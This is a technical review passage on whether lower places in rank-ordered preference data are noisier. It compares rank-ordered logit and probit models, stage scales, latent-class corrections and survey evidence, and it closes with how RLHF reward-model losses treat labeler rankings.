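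Respondents' weak interest in poor options fits the bus rankings better. Bradley and Daly suggest that people may pay more attention to ordering the best options than the worst, which makes sense if they would never choose the worst ones. The fruit experiment supports this only weakly, because noise did not rise clearly below the "buy nothing" line until the analysis included the last places. The Alpine visitors are harder to explain this way, since many of them cared a great deal about which option came last, and their final choices were less noisy than those in the middle. Perhaps people pay attention to whichever end of the ranking has consequences for them.

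Respondents may also be unfamiliar with some options. Someone who has never tried three of the eight sodas on a list can only guess where to rank them, however alert and interested they are. The noise then comes from those sodas and appears at whatever ranks the person gives them. Unfamiliarity could help explain noisy rankings of new products, and physicians' knowledge of the therapies may have kept their late choices steady. It explains less about the bus commuters, who knew buses well, although they had never seen the particular combinations on the cards.

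These explanations are difficult to separate when everyone ranks the same options, as the commuters did. Cards with high fares and poor service usually end up at the bottom, so it is hard to tell whether people are careless about low places or find those cards hard to compare. Bradley and Daly recommend giving different sets of options to different groups. A mediocre card would then rank near the top of a weak set and the bottom of a strong one. If people compared it with its neighbors equally well in both sets, its position in the ranking would not be the source of the noise.

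## Is the extra noise real, or does it come from the model?

Lower ranks can look noisier even when people rank every item with equal care. Yan and Yoo showed this by simulating people who each ranked the items by one set of utilities, without mistakes. The estimated coefficients still shrank as they added lower ranks, because the rank-ordered logit assumes that the random part of utility follows a Gumbel distribution, and in the simulation it followed a different one.

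### One gap measured three ways

Their three-item example, used earlier to show IIA failing, gives A, B and C true utilities of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. The errors are normal, with the same variance as standard Gumbel errors. Given unlimited data, fitting the logit to first choices alone gives 2.326 for A and 1.304 for B. Fitting it to full rankings gives 1.974 and 0.952. An analyst who saw the estimates fall by 15% and 27% would probably conclude that people had chosen their second item less carefully than their first.

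The estimates fall because, without IIA, the gap between B and C depends on which rankings one counts:

- B comes first in 24.7% of rankings and C in 6.7%, which implies a gap of $\ln(24.7/6.7) \approx 1.30$.
- B finishes above C in 72.9% of all rankings, which implies a gap of 0.99.
- Among rankings with A first, B finishes above C in 70.4%, which implies a gap of 0.87.

With Gumbel errors, all three figures would be 1.11, the true gap.

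The first figure is high because B and C usually need a large positive error to beat A and come first, and C needs a larger one than B. The upper tail of a normal distribution thins faster and faster as errors get larger, so A's presence reduces C's chances proportionally more than B's. The Gumbel distribution's upper tail thins at a nearly constant rate, which keeps the odds between B and C the same. The third figure is low because A's win rules out more of B's high draws than C's.

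The gap is 1.30 at the first stage and 0.87 at the second. A model with a separate scale for each stage fits this difference with a second-stage scale of 0.87/1.30, or about 0.67, even though the noise is the same at both stages.

Full rankings recover the relative spacing of the utilities better than first choices do, so it would be wrong to treat the first-choice estimates as the true ones and the full-ranking estimates as a corrupted version. A's true utility is twice B's, and first choices put the ratio at 1.78 while full rankings put it at 2.07. But full rankings are worse at predicting winners. The logit fitted to them predicts that C will come first 9.3% of the time, compared with the true 6.7%, while the logit fitted to first choices reproduces the first-choice percentages exactly.

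### Simulated people who never tire

Yan and Yoo then drew 10,000 random samples of each size and applied the usual likelihood-ratio test for pooling the two stages. With normal errors, the test rejected pooling in 20% of samples of 100 people, 54% of samples of 300 and 78% of samples of 500. The average second-stage scale was between 0.67 and 0.69. With Gumbel errors, the test rejected pooling in 5% to 6% of samples, about the rate expected of a 5% test, and the average scale was close to 1.

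Uniform and logistic errors gave almost the same results as normal ones. A distribution with two peaks gave a scale below 0.5 and led the test to reject in nearly every sample of 300 or more. Collecting more data makes the problem worse because it makes the test more likely to reject.

With more items, the decline continues down the ranking. In an experiment with five items and normal errors, the scales for the second, third and fourth stages averaged 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 in samples of 500. Another experiment added simulated errors to systematic utilities from a real survey about electricity suppliers. With normal errors, the scales for the second and third stages were 0.75 and 0.59, and the test of all three stages rejected in 99% of samples.

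The wrong error distribution can also explain why some constants for particular alternatives in the surveys grew at lower ranks while other coefficients shrank. In the three-item example with uniform errors, adding the second stage raises A's estimated lead over B from 0.94 to 0.96 but lowers B's lead over C from 1.27 to 0.88. So a growing constant doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their values.

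Yan and Yoo suggest treating the usual test as a test of IIA, and it works well as one. A rejection shows that the rank-ordered logit is wrong somewhere, but not that noise is the reason. The simulations don't show that real respondents are equally careful throughout, because the simulated ones were built to be. The Dutch rail travelers provide separate evidence that tiredness adds noise. Their choices became noisier as the interview went on, and they chose between only two trains at a time, so splitting a ranking into stages can't explain the increase.

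### How much of the survey evidence could this explain?

For items with nearly equal utilities, one can calculate the scales that normal errors would produce. Let $e_m$ be the average value of the $m$-th highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. A small increase in an item's utility changes the log-probability of a ranking in proportion to $e_m$, where $m$ is the item's place. Matching this to a rank-ordered logit with a scale for each stage gives, up to a common factor,

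$$\lambda_m = \frac{K-m+1}{K-m}\left(e_m + \sum_{l<m} \frac{\lambda_l}{K-l+1}\right)$$

For three items, the second scale is two thirds of the first, in line with Yan and Yoo's simulations. The Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine cards, and for nine items the formula gives a steep decline. The table compares this decline with the lowest and highest scales from the commuters' three tasks.

| Place being filled | Normal errors, constant noise | Bus commuters |
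|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| 3rd | 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.70 |
| 4th | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.79 |
| 5th | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| 6th | 0.43 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| 7th | 0.38 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| 8th | 0.33 | 0.19 to 0.24 |

Normal errors alone could therefore explain much of the steepest decline in the survey literature, though probably less than the table suggests, because the commuters cared a lot about some features and the decline is usually gentler when utilities differ more. For five items, the formula gives 0.72, 0.57 and 0.46, whereas Yan and Yoo's simulation, with larger differences, gave 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63.

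In the Warsaw students' holiday rankings, by contrast, the scales fell less than the formula predicts. For four items, the formula gives scales of 0.70 and 0.53, but the students' scales were both around 0.85. Either their errors were closer to Gumbel than to normal or their preferences were strong enough to flatten the decline, and neither explanation requires extra noise.

The calculation also shows why the question is so hard to settle from ordinary ranking data. When utilities are nearly equal, a logit with a scale for each stage can predict almost the same rankings as the normal-error model, even though people's care declines across stages in the logit and stays constant in the normal-error model.

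### Assuming normal errors instead

If the assumption of Gumbel errors causes the extra noise, one response is to assume normal errors instead. This gives the rank-ordered probit, where computing the probability of a ranking of $K$ items requires a $(K-1)$-dimensional integral. Nair and colleagues used a fast approximation to fit the probit at every ranking depth and compared it with the logit.

They simulated rankings of eight items under four error distributions, with 50 datasets of 500 people for each. With normal, uniform or logistic errors, the probit's coefficients shrank much less than the logit's as lower ranks were added. With Gumbel errors, the logit's coefficients were stable and the probit's grew. So the probit can also misrepresent lower ranks, in the opposite direction.

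Adding a scale for each stage stabilized the coefficients of both models under all four distributions. With the scales, each extra rank also improved predictions of first choices in new data. The simulated people's noise was constant, so the scales were correcting for the wrong error distribution. A scale can therefore improve predictions without measuring how careful people were.

Nair and colleagues then analyzed two real surveys. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The logit's scales fell with depth, and three of them were statistically significant at the 10% level. The probit's scales fell less, and none was close to significant. Nair and colleagues took this as very strong evidence that the logit had created the decline. That conclusion is too strong, because a moderate real decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 91.

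The second survey had 903 rankings of four hypothetical buses by minibus operators in Hong Kong. Again the probit's scales fell less than the logit's, but this time the probit's fall was significant at the 5% level. The probit also fit the rankings better, so normal errors seem the better assumption for these operators. This is the best evidence from the probit studies that some of the extra noise is real and that the logit exaggerates it. It isn't conclusive, because the operators' errors might be neither normal nor Gumbel, or the operators might have differed in what they wanted from a bus.

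The probit paper with the two surveys correctly restates Yan and Yoo's argument that the shrinkage comes from the failure of IIA. But it also credits them with a remedy they didn't propose in 2014, which is to let coefficients vary between people and add latent classes (groups with different preferences). That is closer to *The perceived unreliability of rank-ordered data* (Yoo, 2012), which found that letting coefficients vary reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

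An earlier paper from the same group, *An Application of a Rank Ordered Probit Modeling Approach* (Nair, Astroza and colleagues, 2017), wrongly attributes the shrinking coefficients to the items left at lower ranks being closer together in utility. It claims that this closeness pushes the coefficients toward zero in any model that splits a ranking into choices. In Yan and Yoo's simulations with Gumbel errors, the remaining items were also close together, but the coefficients didn't shrink, because the logit already allows for close pairs being harder to predict.

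### Estimating without an error distribution

Yan and Yoo's own remedy was a method that does not specify the error distribution. They called for one in 2014 and developed it in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (2019). The method is semiparametric, meaning it keeps the usual formula for systematic utility but assumes little about the errors.

Their generalized maximum score estimator uses every pair of items in every ranking. A pair scores a point if the item with the higher fitted utility was also ranked higher, and the estimates are the coefficients that score the most points. With complete rankings, the estimator needs only the weak assumption that, despite the errors, the item with the higher systematic utility in any pair is more likely to be ranked higher. Normal and Gumbel errors both satisfy this. The noise can also differ between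 people or between items, and under mild conditions people can differ in their tastes.

In Yan and Yoo's simulations with four items, the estimator's average error on the main coefficient was under 3% with complete rankings in all six populations. Standard models did worse when their assumptions failed. In two populations where the noise differed between items, a logit that let tastes vary was nearly right when fitted to first choices but off by more than 13% when fitted to complete rankings, although every simulated ranking was perfectly reliable. So even a flexible, almost correct model can give estimates that change as more of the ranking is used.

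Adding lower ranks made the new estimator more accurate. In one of those two populations, its average error was about 22% with first choices alone, 8% with the top two places and almost zero with complete rankings. A complete ranking gives the order of every pair, which lets the estimator rely on weaker assumptions. Yan and Yoo therefore reject the common advice to trust first-choice estimates over full-ranking estimates whenever the two disagree.

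The flexible estimator requires at least one feature that varies continuously over a wide range. It also needs eight times as much data to halve its error, whereas standard methods need four times as much. With Gumbel errors and 500 complete rankings, its typical error was 0.19 for a coefficient of 1, compared with 0.07 for the rank-ordered logit. A smoothed version converges somewhat faster, but its 95% confidence intervals for the main coefficient contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

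A more basic limitation is that the estimator can't measure scale. Doubling every coefficient leaves the order of the fitted utilities unchanged, so the method recovers only the ratios between coefficients. If lower ranks were noisier but reflected the same values, those ratios would be the same at every depth. Stable estimates would therefore suggest that people's values were the same throughout the ranking, but not that they ranked the bottom items carefully.

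Estimates that changed with depth would also be ambiguous, because the estimator needs stronger assumptions when it uses only the top of a ranking. Yan and Yoo acknowledge this and leave it to future research to develop a valid test of consistency, one that is equally robust at every depth.

### Do people change their criteria as they go down the list?

A third explanation is that people look for different things when they rank the lower items, as some of the surveys suggested. In a model with one set of values for the whole ranking, this change might appear as noise.

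School choice allows a large test, because families often rank many schools and the rankings affect where their children go. In *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023) studied rankings of kindergarten programs in San Francisco, where families could choose from about 150 programs. They fitted their models to one year's lists from 5,115 households, with an average of about ten programs per list, and tested the models on the next year's lists.

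They tried two ways of letting preferences change down the list. One fitted separate coefficients for different places in the ranking, with a penalty that kept the coefficients for neighboring places similar. The other let each choice depend on the programs the family had already listed:

$$V_j = \delta_j + \beta^\top x_j + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A} u_{jk}$$

$\delta_j$ is the general appeal of program $j$, and $x_j$ holds features such as its distance from the family's home. $A$ is the set of programs already listed, and $u_{jk}$ is the boost that program $j$ gets from having program $k$ on the list. At the first choice, $A$ is empty, so the last term disappears.

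Letting choices depend on earlier ones improved predictions at lower ranks far more than fitting separate coefficients did. Even knowing only the family's first choice helped considerably. Separate coefficients mainly improved predictions of the first choice and added little at lower ranks, perhaps because fewer families had listed enough programs to estimate those coefficients well.

The better model's success doesn't show that families changed their criteria, although Awadelkarim and colleagues present both models as ways to capture preferences that change with rank. The clearest pattern it learned was that a family that had listed one special education program was much more likely to list another. A family whose child needs special education has that need from the start, but the model has no record of that need until the family makes its first choice. Awadelkarim and colleagues describe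 the model as picking up "household signals".

Suppose, for example, that labelers rank two detailed and two short responses. Half the labelers give detailed responses a reward of 2 and short ones 0, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone's errors are Gumbel, with constant noise. Averaged over all labelers, the four responses are equally popular, so a model that assumes all labelers share the same rewards gives each of the three remaining responses a one-in-three chance of second place. But if a detailed response comes first, the other detailed response comes second about 70% of the time, even though no labeler's criteria change between choices.

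The school results therefore fit Yan and Yoo's argument better than the idea that criteria change. Differences in taste that the model omits end up in the error term, so the errors for similar items are correlated and IIA fails. Separate coefficients for each place should have detected changing criteria more directly, but they helped little at lower ranks.

Awadelkarim and colleagues also proved that a model in which choices depend on the programs already listed is equivalent to one in which choices depend on the programs still available. Rankings alone therefore can't show which set of programs families had in mind.

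The physicians' rankings of life-sustaining therapies are a more plausible case of changing criteria. The estimated coefficients shifted between the early and late choices without shrinking much, whereas extra noise or normal errors would be expected to shrink them. But lasting differences between physicians could have caused some of the shift.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Bradley and Daly's idea of giving different groups different sets of options could help here. Researchers could randomly assign some labelers to rank responses B and C among weak alternatives and others to rank them among strong ones. They would then count how often B finishes above C in every ranking, whatever positions the two responses take.

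If each labeler orders responses by a single set of utilities, this percentage should be the same in both groups. That holds for any error distribution and however much labelers differ in taste, because adding other responses to a ranking doesn't change which of B and C has the higher utility. This comparison avoids the problem in the three-item example, where the gap between B and C appeared to change only because the analyst looked at a different subset of rankings each time.

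Extra noise at the bottom would pull the percentage toward 50% in the group with strong alternatives. If it fell from 73% to 62%, 200 labelers in each group would be just about enough to detect the difference. Labelers changing their criteria could move the percentage in either direction, or even put C ahead, depending on which features B and C differ in. Researchers would need many pairs like B and C to distinguish the two patterns. They would also have to account for the possibility that strong alternatives change how labelers see B and C, for example by exposing a mistake that both responses share.

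The error term in a random utility model combines a person's lasting tastes, which the researcher can't see, with momentary lapses. A single ranking can't separate them. Asking the same people to rank the same responses again some weeks later would help, because only the lasting tastes should reappear. Economists already repeat surveys for similar reasons. For example, *Temporal stability of stated preferences* (Doiron and Yoo, 2016) examined how stable people's stated preferences for junior nursing jobs were over time.

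For rankings, researchers would have to compare pairs with similar reward gaps at the top and the bottom. If the lower ranks are noisier, people will reverse more of the bottom pairs when they rank the responses again. If people change their criteria instead, they may repeat the lower part of their ranking as reliably as the top, but different features of the responses will predict its order.

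## How can a model allow for noisier lower ranks, and how deep a ranking is worth using?

Whatever makes the lower places look noisy, someone fitting a model can drop them, keep them at a lower scale, estimate which people ordered them meaningfully, or give them less weight. The choice depends on how much information the lower places add and how badly they distort the estimates if the model treats them like the top ones.

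### How much each stage adds

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. The variance of a good estimate is about one divided by the information, so doubling the information halves the variance. In a softmax choice among $m$ equally good items, each item has a probability of $1/m$, and the information summed over the items' rewards (the trace of the information matrix) is

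$$m \times \frac{1}{m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

Ranking four equally good items means choosing the best of four, then of the remaining three, then of the remaining two. These choices provide 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50 units of information. The total is 1.92 units, or 2.6 times the information in the first choice alone.

Now suppose the three stages have known scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5. At a scale of $\lambda$, the choice depends on $\lambda$ times the reward gap, so a small change in the gap shifts the choice probabilities only $\lambda$ times as much. Information grows with the square of that shift, so the second stage keeps 49% of its information and the third keeps 25%.

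| Ranking depth | Information with equal scales | Information with scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.42 (1.9 times a first choice) | 1.08 (1.4 times) |
| 3 (full ranking) | 1.92 (2.6 times) | 1.20 (1.6 times) |

The loss is greater in long rankings. With equal scales at every stage, a full ranking of nine equally good items carries 6.9 times the information of a first choice. With the scales that Bradley and Daly estimated for Stockholm bus stops, the ratio falls to 2.2, and the last three stages supply 8% of the total.

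### What a single scale gets wrong

A noisy stage still adds some information if the model uses the right scale for it, but it biases the estimates if the model uses a scale of 1 throughout. In the running example, A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the gaps between neighbors are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If labelers rank them with scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5 at the three stages, a rank-ordered logit with one scale estimates those gaps as 0.94, 0.36 and 0.31, however many rankings it has.

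Labelers compare C and D mostly in the noisier stages, so the model recovers only 62% of the gap at the bottom, compared with 94% of the gap at the top, and rescaling the rewards can't correct both.

### Stopping at a chosen depth

The oldest correction is to use only the top of the ranking. Van Dijk's *Essays on Finite Mixture Models* (2009) describes several rules that Chapman and Staelin considered in 1982 for choosing how many ranks to use, which they called the "explosion depth". One rule uses the pooling test. A researcher can start with first choices, add one stage at a time, and stop when the test finds that the new stage has different coefficients.

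Truncation is easy to apply, but it treats every place above the cut as equally reliable and uses the same cut for everybody. The pooling test shows only whether a difference between stages is detectable in the data. To judge accuracy, the researcher needs to know whether the bias from including another stage outweighs the gain in precision.

Suppose people rank four items with scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5 for the first, second and third choices, and a feature of the items has a coefficient of 0.3 per standard deviation. A model that assumes a single scale recovers about 77% of this coefficient from full rankings, 86% from the top two places and all of it from first choices, but first choices give the largest variance. The best depth in this example gets shallower as the dataset grows. Full rankings give the smallest mean squared error up to about 60 rankings, the top two places do best from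 there to about 350, and first choices do best beyond that.

Precision can still matter even for a reward model trained on tens of thousands of rankings, because the model learns many features at once and some of them appear in only a few prompts.

Truncation can also discard good judgments, because normally distributed errors can make the pooling test reject even when people rank every item with equal care.

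### A separate scale for each stage

Hausman and Ruud's model gives each stage of the ranking its own scale, so it can use the lower ranks without treating them as equally reliable as the top ones. But it assumes that noise changes from stage to stage in the same way for everyone.

Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, fitted this model to a Dutch survey in which 2,261 people ranked 16 political goals, such as fighting crime and protecting freedom of speech. The scale fell from 1 for the first choice to 0.54 for the eighth and 0.22 for the fifteenth, the choice between the last two goals. Their model also let each person's liking for each goal vary according to a normal distribution, so normal errors are a less likely explanation for this decline than for declines in models with only Gumbel errors.

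Yan and Yoo point out that no distribution of errors around one fixed set of utilities can produce the model. Suppose a labeler has a single utility for each response and ranks the responses from highest utility to lowest. If first choices follow softmax in sets of every size, the errors must be Gumbel. But with Gumbel errors, the second choice must also follow softmax with the same scale as the first.

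Different scales therefore require new errors at each stage, and the probability that one response finishes above another then depends on the other responses in the set. In the running example, B beats C 62% of the time if the labeler sees only those two, but finishes above C 59% of the time in a ranking of all four with scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5. With one fixed set of utilities, the two percentages would be the same.

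The model can still be useful. A researcher can define the reward as the value behind first choices and use the other scales to describe how later choices depart from it. But the estimated scales then describe a process of making choices, and interpreting them as the spread of one person's utilities would be a mistake.

### When people differ in how far they can rank

A single scale for each stage also hides differences between people. If the scale at fifth place is 0.5, everyone might be somewhat unsure, or some people might be ranking carefully while the rest guess. These two cases lead to different choices. Suppose half the labelers are careful, with a scale of 1, and the other half guess. For two responses one point apart in reward, 62% of labelers prefer the better one, just as they would if everyone had a scale of 0.47. For responses three points apart, the figure is 73% with the mixed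 group but 80% with the common scale, because guessers get even obvious comparisons wrong half the time.

Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, dealt with this by dividing people into latent classes, groups whose membership the researcher infers from the rankings. People in class $d$ order their top $d$ items according to the rank-ordered logit and put the rest in random order. If $\pi_d$ is the share of people in class $d$, the probability of a ranking is

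$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{d=0}^{K-1} \frac{\pi_d}{(K-d)!} \prod_{m=1}^{d} \frac{e^{r_{(m)}}}{\sum_{j=m}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

The factorial counts the possible orders of the items that the person ranks at random. Ordinary truncation can omit this factor because it is the same for everyone. Here it differs between classes, so it affects each person's probability of belonging to each class.

For example, suppose 10% of labelers guess the whole ranking and 90% order all four responses by the standard model. The probability that a labeler guessed is 2.5% if the ranking is ABCD and 61% if it is the reverse, DCBA. So during training, DCBA changes the rewards only 39% as much as it would if the model assumed that nobody guessed. The model thus gives less weight to unlikely rankings without a separate test of each labeler.

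In van Dijk's simulations, 1,000 people ranked four items. Thirty percent could identify only their first choice, 30% could rank their top two, and 40% could rank all four. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary rank-ordered logit shrank all but one of the nine coefficients toward zero, by 4% to 56%. Using first choices alone gave almost unbiased estimates. The latent-class model was also almost unbiased, and its typical errors were about 17% smaller than those from first choices alone, or 23% smaller if the researcher knew in advance that nobody guessed the first choice.

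Van Dijk also applied the model to the 91 Dutch students who ranked gaming platforms. In a simplified version, an estimated 21% of them guessed everything, 27% could name only a favorite and 52% ordered all six platforms. The effect of already owning a platform was 1.71, close to the 1.78 estimated from first choices, while the ordinary rank-ordered logit gave 0.97.

With so few students, the standard error for ownership fell only slightly, from 0.38 with first choices to 0.35, and the standard error for the GameCube's general appeal rose from 0.59 to 1.16. Nair and colleagues later fitted a probit to the same survey and found no significant decline in scale, so the large share of guessers may partly result from the logit's error distribution.

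Unusual tastes can also look like guessing. In the example above, a labeler who sincerely prefers D to A looks like a guesser because the model assumes that everyone shares the same rewards. Castelein and colleagues warn about this problem. Fok and colleagues had estimated that 4% of respondents to a political survey could not rank even their first goal meaningfully. When Castelein and colleagues let people's values differ in their analysis of the same survey, the estimate fell to zero. In RLHF, a model that assumes shared rewards could reduce the influence of labelers with minority opinions.

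Castelein and colleagues extended the latent-class model so that a person's noise can change gradually as they go down the list. Each person moves from careful ranking to noisier choices to guessing, and may become careful again near the bottom. In the version that fit the political rankings best, 10% of careful respondents became noisier after their first choice, none after the second and 17% after each later one. Noise in this second phase was 2.3 times as high as in the careful phase.

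This version fit better than a separate scale for each stage and used five fewer parameters. A version that allowed only careful ranking followed by pure guessing fit slightly worse than the stage scales. Respondents therefore differed in how soon their choices became noisy, but most did not go straight from careful ranking to guessing.

A more direct way to find how deep someone can rank is to ask them. In the American fruit experiment, people put "buy nothing" in their ranking, which marked how many products they would consider. Using only the products above that mark raised the share of correctly predicted first choices from 60.0% to 61.1%. The improvement is small, and the position of the mark depends on how much people like the products, so it doesn't measure their ability to rank. Labelers could instead stop ranking when they can no longer tell the remaining responses apart.

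### Weights on pairs

Engineers who train on pairs can give less weight to pairs from lower in the ranking, as long as they follow Zhao and Xia's rule that the weight must depend only on the position of the higher-ranked response.

If the lower places are noisier, weighting the pairs reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a weight only changes how much a pair counts, and the formula for the pair's probability still assumes a scale of 1. The table compares methods for four nearly equal responses ranked with scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5.

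| Method | Share of a small true effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Full likelihood, one scale | 77% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 82% |
| Top two places, one scale | 86% |
| All pairs, weight halved at each stage | 90% |
| First choices only | 100% |
| Full likelihood, correct scales | 100% |

Weights alone remove the bias only if all the lower weights are zero, which truncates each ranking to its first choice. One can instead put the scale inside the formula, using $\sigma(\lambda_m(r_i - r_j))$ for each pair that the response in place $m$ wins. If the scales are right, any weights that follow Zhao and Xia's rule then give consistent estimates.

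Reducing the lower weights is also a gamble, because it would bias the rewards if the errors were normal and the noise constant.

### A stage-scaled loss for a reward model

The likelihood with a scale for each stage becomes a training loss in the same way as the ordinary rank-ordered logit:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{m=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\lambda_m r(x,\,y_{(m)})}}{\sum_{j=m}^{K} e^{\lambda_m r(x,\,y_{(j)})}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1$$

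With scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5, the loss for the ranking ABCD is 1.91, compared with 1.70 when every scale is 1. A training step lowers D's reward by 0.46 instead of 0.64 (before multiplying by the learning rate), because the loss multiplies each stage's adjustments by its scale. The scales add negligible computation.

One scale has to stay fixed, because otherwise the network could double every reward and halve every scale without changing any probability. It is safest to fix the first scale in advance. Setting the unit afterwards by whichever stage looks least noisy can inflate the coefficients, because that stage tends to be one whose noise the researchers have underestimated by chance. When Castelein and colleagues tried this on simulated data from 1,000 people who each made 15 choices with constant noise, their estimates of a coefficient of 1 averaged 1.17.

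The rewards must also be the same at every stage, but this assumption helps less to identify the scales in a neural network than in an economist's model. An economist typically assumes that price has one coefficient, so a weaker effect of price among the lower choices implies a lower scale. A reward model can assign almost any rewards to bad responses. If C and D were compared only in the last stage, a reward gap of 0.5 with a scale of 0.5 would give the same choice probabilities as a gap of 0.25 with a scale of 1.

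In practice, C and D are also available to choose in the earlier stages, and how often each is chosen there shows the gap between them at the higher scales. But weak responses are rarely chosen early, and the logit's predictions of how often this happens depend heavily on the shape of the error distribution. The estimates would be more reliable if similar responses appeared near the top of some rankings and near the bottom of others.

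A network that overfits by memorizing the training rankings can make even random choices look predictable, so it would be better to estimate the scales on rankings it has not seen. Castelein and colleagues similarly warn that fitting too many phases to a few choices per person can produce a phase where choices seem perfectly predictable.

If rankings vary in length, as InstructGPT's did, engineers also have to decide which stages should share a scale. Third place in a ranking of four is a choice between the last two responses, but in a ranking of nine it is a choice among seven. Numbering the stages from the top assumes that these two choices are equally noisy, while numbering them by how many responses remain assumes that choices among the same number of responses are. Testing both on held-out rankings could show which predicts better.

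### How much surveys gain from ranking

Survey designers have measured the benefit of ranking in simulations and with real respondents. *Rank-order choice-based conjoint experiments* (Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek, 2011) reports considerable improvements in accuracy from each extra ranking step. The working paper behind it, *Rank-order conjoint experiments*, simulated surveys in which 50 people judged nine sets of four products. With sets designed for rankings, asking for the second-best product as well as the best made the coefficients 62% more accurate. Asking for the third-best, which completes the ranking, improved accuracy by another 30%. A survey with full rankings would therefore need about half as many people as one with only first choices for the same accuracy.

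For twelve sets of three products, a full ranking improved accuracy by 49% to 55%, depending on how the researchers chose the sets. Sets designed for single choices worked nearly as well for rankings as sets designed for rankings, while randomly chosen sets did worse. In *Obtaining more information from conjoint experiments by best-worst choices* (2010), the same researchers found that best-worst questions also give considerably more information than single choices.

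The simulated people were equally reliable at every rank, so these estimates are optimistic. If second and third choices had scales of 0.7 and 0.5, the gain from the second place would fall from 62% to roughly 30%, and the gain from the third would fall from 30% to roughly 9%.

Results from real respondents are therefore more useful. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, ran two online experiments in which people judged fictional candidates for the US Congress. The first, with 2,211 people, also covered federal budgets. Some chose between two options six times and others ranked three options four times, so everybody saw twelve options. Ranking made the standard errors 12% smaller for candidates and 13% smaller for budgets, well short of the theoretical 33%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to differences between people and to the correlation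 among each person's answers.

In the second experiment, 2,837 people judged four sets of two, four or six candidates. Standard errors were 42% smaller with sets of four than with pairs, and 55% smaller with sets of six. Matching the precision of sets of four with pairs would take about three times as many people, and matching sets of six would take about five times as many. Part of the gain came from showing more candidates, but one ranking of six still gave standard errors 30% smaller than three separate pairs. Ranking took longer, but sets of four still gave 32% more precision per minute than pairs, and sets of six gave 42% more.

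Robinson and colleagues later showed people two of the candidates again and asked them to choose. The new choice contradicted the earlier answer 13% of the time for people who had judged pairs, and about 22% of the time for those who had ranked four or six. If random mistakes in the rankings caused the whole increase, the estimated effects of the candidates' features should have been about a quarter smaller in the ranking groups. None of the 20 effects differed significantly between pairs and sets of four, and only two did between pairs and sets of six. Testing each effect separately could miss some general shrinkage, but people who judged pairs may also have contradicted themselves less because they remembered their choices better than others remembered the details of a longer ranking.

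The lower places did contain real preferences. People also rated each candidate from 0 to 100. The correlation between these ratings and their choices or rankings rose from 0.47 with pairs to 0.60 with sets of four and 0.65 with sets of six. When the researchers kept only the top choice from each ranking, the correlation stayed between 0.43 and 0.47. They recommend ranking four items in most surveys, as a compromise between precision, reliability and effort.

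They also found that candidates listed lower on the screen received worse ranks, regardless of their features. Randomizing the display order kept this from biasing the estimates, and it would make sense to do the same for labelers ranking responses. But a candidate's profile has only six short features, so four long chatbot responses may be harder to rank than four candidates.

If a survey asks for only one choice beyond the first, the type of question matters too. *Two for the price of one* found that asking for the best and second best gave the most statistically efficient second choices, while those from best-worst questions performed worst. Respondents found ranking the easiest method and preferred it.

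## Do the training losses used in RLHF allow for noisier lower ranks?

The standard losses don't allow for noisier lower ranks. The all-pairs loss and the Plackett-Luce loss both assume that a reward gap of a given size predicts people's preferences equally well anywhere in a ranking. Some newer losses put more weight on the top of the ranking, and two methods let the noise differ between prompts. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no RLHF loss that estimates a separate scale for each rank, though one may exist.

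### One scale for the whole ranking

The all-pairs loss applies the same logistic function to every pair, so if two responses are one point apart in reward, the predicted preference is 73%, whether they came first and second or eighth and ninth. The Plackett-Luce loss also uses one fixed scale for all stages. The code for it in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds up the negative log-probabilities of the stages and divides by $K-1$, so every stage counts equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same formula. According to Lambert, developers used this loss for Starling 7B and 34B, two popular early RLHF models.

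Some versions contain a constant that looks like a scale, but it applies equally to all stages, so it can't make the bottom of a ranking noisier than the top. In the ranking form of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues derived, this constant is $\beta$, which multiplies every implied reward. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides every reward by a temperature, and a higher temperature means noisier rankings.

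The reward model can't account for noisier lower ranks by itself, because its input is a prompt and a response, without the response's place in the ranking. If labelers order poor responses unreliably, training can lower the predicted confidence only by moving the rewards of those responses closer together. In the running example, A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and labelers rank them with scales of 1, 0.7 and 0.5. The true gaps between adjacent rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, but the all-pairs loss gives 0.95, 0.39 and 0.35, and the Plackett-Luce loss does slightly worse.

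### When compressed rewards matter

Best-of-n sampling is the use of a reward model least sensitive to compression at the bottom of the reward scale. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Compression doesn't change the order of the rewards, so the system keeps the same response. Even if all n responses are poor, the best one still ranks first unless other errors in the reward model are larger than the narrowed gaps between rewards.

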